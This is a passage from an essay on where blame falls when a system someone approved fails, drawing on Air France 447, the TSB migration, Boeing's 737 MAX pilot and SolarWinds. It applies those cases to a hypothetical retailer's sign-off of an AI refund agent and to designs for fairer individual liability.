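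Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and was starting to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

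Elish says this is more than scapegoating, because it can happen even if nobody intends it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

Blame sometimes falls on the software instead of the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the software was publicly blamed. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the press reported it. A company could learn from this to finish its investigation before naming anyone.

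Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and more about operators than about the people who approve systems. For the refund agent, the closest equivalent to an operator is whoever reads the log at night. Having a named signer may protect that person, because Hallam accepted in writing an argument that relied on someone noticing bad refunds at 3 a.m. Hallam would be in the crumple zone herself if she couldn't get the evidence or couldn't refuse to sign.

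### What extra signers add

Adding signers spreads the blame and gives the company more chances to catch a fault. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60% of faults. If three such reviewers work independently, and any of them can stop the launch, all three will miss 40% × 40% × 40%, or 6.4%, of faults, so together they catch 93.6%.

But each reviewer may relax because the other two are checking. If each now catches only 25%, the three together miss 75% × 75% × 75%, or 42.2%, and catch 57.8%, slightly less than one careful reviewer. The 25% is an assumption. Three reviewers still beat one if each catches more than about 26%, so they would have to relax a lot to cancel the benefit.

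The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. This is often false, because they usually read the same file. Suppose 30% of faults leave no trace in that file. Each reviewer could still catch 60% of all faults by spotting most of the rest, but three reviewers together would catch only 69.8%, and no number of reviewers could catch more than 70%.

| Reviewers | Each catches | Together they catch |
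|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 60% | 60% |
| Three, independent | 60% | 93.6% |
| Three, each relying on the others | 25% | 57.8% |
| Three, when 30% of faults aren't in the file | 60% | 69.8% |
| Three, independent, but two must object to stop the launch | 60% | 64.8% |

Extra reviewers also stop more good agents. If each wrongly refuses 5% of sound agents, three will refuse about 14% between them.

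Reviewers can also influence each other, for example if the second one sees the first one's signature or they all report to the person who wants the launch. The company should have each reviewer record a decision before seeing the others', but it would probably gain more by giving them different work. One could read the file, another could try to trick the agent into overpaying, and the third could ask the night shift how the log checks are actually done.

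### The TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had many more than three people checking. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer platform built by SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish parent company. Online, telephone and branch banking failed almost immediately. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

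Regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in 2022, according to the Bank of England. The following April, the banking supervisor fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The law firm Linklaters noted that many people were surprised that the supervisor, not the FCA, was the first to penalise someone under the conduct rules for senior managers.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what Abarca signed. Each member of the bank's executive committee attested that their part of the business was ready. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph saying that SABIS was ready too. He based that paragraph on a letter SABIS had sent him 12 days earlier, when some tests were unfinished, and wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS had relied in turn on assurances from the most important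 subcontractors, and all but one of those assurances listed work still to do.

The board received a 972-page memo recommending the move, but SABIS's letter wasn't in any of the board's papers. TSB also had a risk team, internal auditors and consultants who produced more than 40 reports. But when the board and the other executives signed off, they relied on Abarca's reading of the letter to judge whether SABIS was ready.

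Abarca knew that tests were outstanding when SABIS wrote the letter. He had also helped write a report on problems with services that had already moved to the platform. He managed the relationship with SABIS and could have asked for an updated letter, but didn't. His control was limited because SABIS used 85 subcontractors that had no contract with TSB.

He could probably have refused to sign, since he had played a key part in postponing the move once before. Refusing would have mattered a great deal because TSB could not realistically return to the old platform after the move. So he doesn't fit Elish's description well. The regulator argued that he failed to check something he was responsible for checking, but did not find that he was dishonest or reckless. He settled, so no tribunal tested the case. The directors could also have asked to see the letter.

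Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. The regulator didn't list this among his failings, but it may have made the letter easier for him to believe. If Hallam relies on her supplier's word, she should attach the supplier's letter with all its caveats and ask on the day she signs whether it is still true.

### The Boeing pilot and the jury

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His job was to tell the FAA group that set pilots' training how the new model differed from the old one. He didn't approve the aircraft or design MCAS, the software involved in both crashes.

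Prosecutors said Forkner learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it from the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the FAA then removed all mention of MCAS from the report airlines used to plan training. Forkner faced up to 20 years in prison on each of four counts of wire fraud.

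His lawyers argued that he had not known about critical changes Boeing's engineers had made and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. In March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit him. One juror suggested that the case was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", *Flying* magazine reported.

What Forkner knew is still in dispute. The acquittal means prosecutors didn't prove he meant to deceive anyone, not that he told the FAA everything it needed. He controlled what he told one part of the agency, but he had no power over the design of MCAS. If he knew about the change, he could have refused to let the training report go out without mentioning it.

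The Boeing pilot comes closer than Abarca to being in a crumple zone. Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco* reports that he was the only individual prosecuted, while Boeing settled for $2.5 billion. The juror's remark nearly describes the problem of many hands. A fraud trial handles that problem poorly because it determines whether one person lied, and information can also get lost between people who are each telling the truth as they know it.

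### The SolarWinds security chief

In 2020 the American software company SolarWinds discovered that attackers had broken into its Orion product. Three years later the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The evidence included emails, presentations and self-assessments in which Brown and his colleagues had noted weaknesses.

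In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC announced that it was dropping the case for good, "in the exercise of its discretion". It added that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so other security chiefs can't rely on it as a precedent.

Brown knew about some of the weaknesses because finding them was his job, but he had less control over what the company published. By the end, the case centred on a public "Security Statement" that he did not draft, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*. The law firm adds that SolarWinds wrote the statement for customers nearly a year before the company had any public investors. Brown could presumably have objected to the wording, but no trial established whether he should have.

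### How fear of blame changes behaviour

More than fifty security specialists and groups asked the court to dismiss the SolarWinds case. They argued in their brief (Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations, 2024) that if regulators use internal warnings as evidence, people will write fewer of them. They warned that security teams might avoid routine self-assessments for fear of what they would find, and wrote that these teams "should not have to consult lawyers before sending an email". American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reported a similar fear across the industry.

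This could easily happen with AI agents. Suppose Hallam writes "I'm worried about the second copy" in the file, approves the agent anyway, and later has to explain that sentence to a lawyer. The next signer will keep such worries to themselves, and nobody will fix the second copy.

The brief also warned that capable people would leave the job or turn it down. In a 2022 survey it cites, more than half of security chiefs said the role carried significant personal risks, but the survey counted stress and burnout as well as financial liability. Another survey in the brief found that 45% of companies had no security chief, but it dates from 2021, two years before the SEC sued Brown. The brief came from people with an obvious interest in the outcome, and most of its argument was a prediction. Its point about written warnings is still convincing, because it assumes only that people who have watched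 a colleague get sued will be ordinarily cautious.

Signers may also refuse agents that the company would be better off running. Suppose an agent would save the retailer $100,000 a year and has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $10,000, so the retailer should probably run it. But Hallam gets none of the savings and takes a 2% chance of losing her job if she signs. If she refuses, nobody will blame her for the lost savings.

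People who can't refuse to sign off may protect themselves with paperwork. Nobody can tell from TSB's 972-page file how many pages were meant to help the board decide. At two minutes a page, a director would have needed more than 32 hours to read it, and the memo was dated four days before the meeting. A long file can make the board look fully informed even if the most useful letter is missing.

### Designs for fairer liability

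The Prudential Regulation Authority defends the Abarca fine by saying it punished him for what he failed to do, not for the outage itself. A senior manager has to take "reasonable steps", and the regulator concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. This standard protects a signer who checks properly but whose system fails anyway.

Judging managers by whether they acted reasonably doesn't remove luck entirely. The regulator investigated because the migration failed, and it considered the disruption when it set the fine. A manager who relied on an equally weak letter before a successful migration would probably never have heard from the regulator. The retailer could correct for this by examining some approvals where nothing went wrong. "Reasonable" is also vague, so cautious managers will produce paperwork to show that they met the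 standard.

The security chiefs' brief pointed to a more lenient standard. It said the SEC usually takes action against compliance staff only for misconduct unrelated to their compliance work or for a "wholesale failure" to do that work. Abarca would probably have escaped punishment under that standard, since he got a letter and signed an attestation. The standard would make the signer's job easier to fill, but it would leave a good deal of carelessness unpunished.

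The strongest defenders of no-blame reporting are in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though accidents and crimes aren't covered. The retailer could similarly promise not to discipline a log reader who admits to missing a check, but still discipline one who marks a missed check as done. Some careless people would go unpunished, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a report that arrives before the money is gone. Customers who have already lost something will still want someone to be held responsible.

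Recorded dissent protects people who objected and lost the argument, as McDonald did over Challenger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its employees file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. By Thompson's criteria, an engineer who objected in writing and had no power to stop the launch is much less responsible than a colleague who stayed quiet. But if any objection protects the person who makes it, people will object to everything. An objection should therefore identify a specific fault and what would fix it.

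Under an indemnity, the company covers a signer's legal costs and sometimes the penalty. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows this for officers who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. Without indemnity, few people on an ordinary salary could afford to sign for anything that might end in court. The objection is that a signer who can't lose money has less reason to be careful. The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff, so staff still have some reason to be careful. The retailer could promise to pay for Hallam's defence but not for any penalty she incurs by lying or by signing without opening the file.

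None of these protections pays the customers back, so the company has to be liable as well. British regulators fined both TSB and Abarca, and TSB's fine was about 600 times as large. Fining only the company would be simpler and would spare individuals, but shareholders would bear the cost, and the people who made the decision might already have left. It would also treat responsibility as collective, an approach Thompson rejected. If regulators fined only the individual, the company could appoint another signer and change nothing.

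Elish's argument also implies that the people who designed the system should answer for their part. If the retailer can get its supplier to promise notice of changes, the contract could also make the supplier pay for losses caused by unannounced changes. But if the agent loses $16,000 through a risk described in the attestation, and everyone did the checks they had promised, the retailer should bear the loss without punishing anyone, because it asked Hallam to accept that risk on its behalf.
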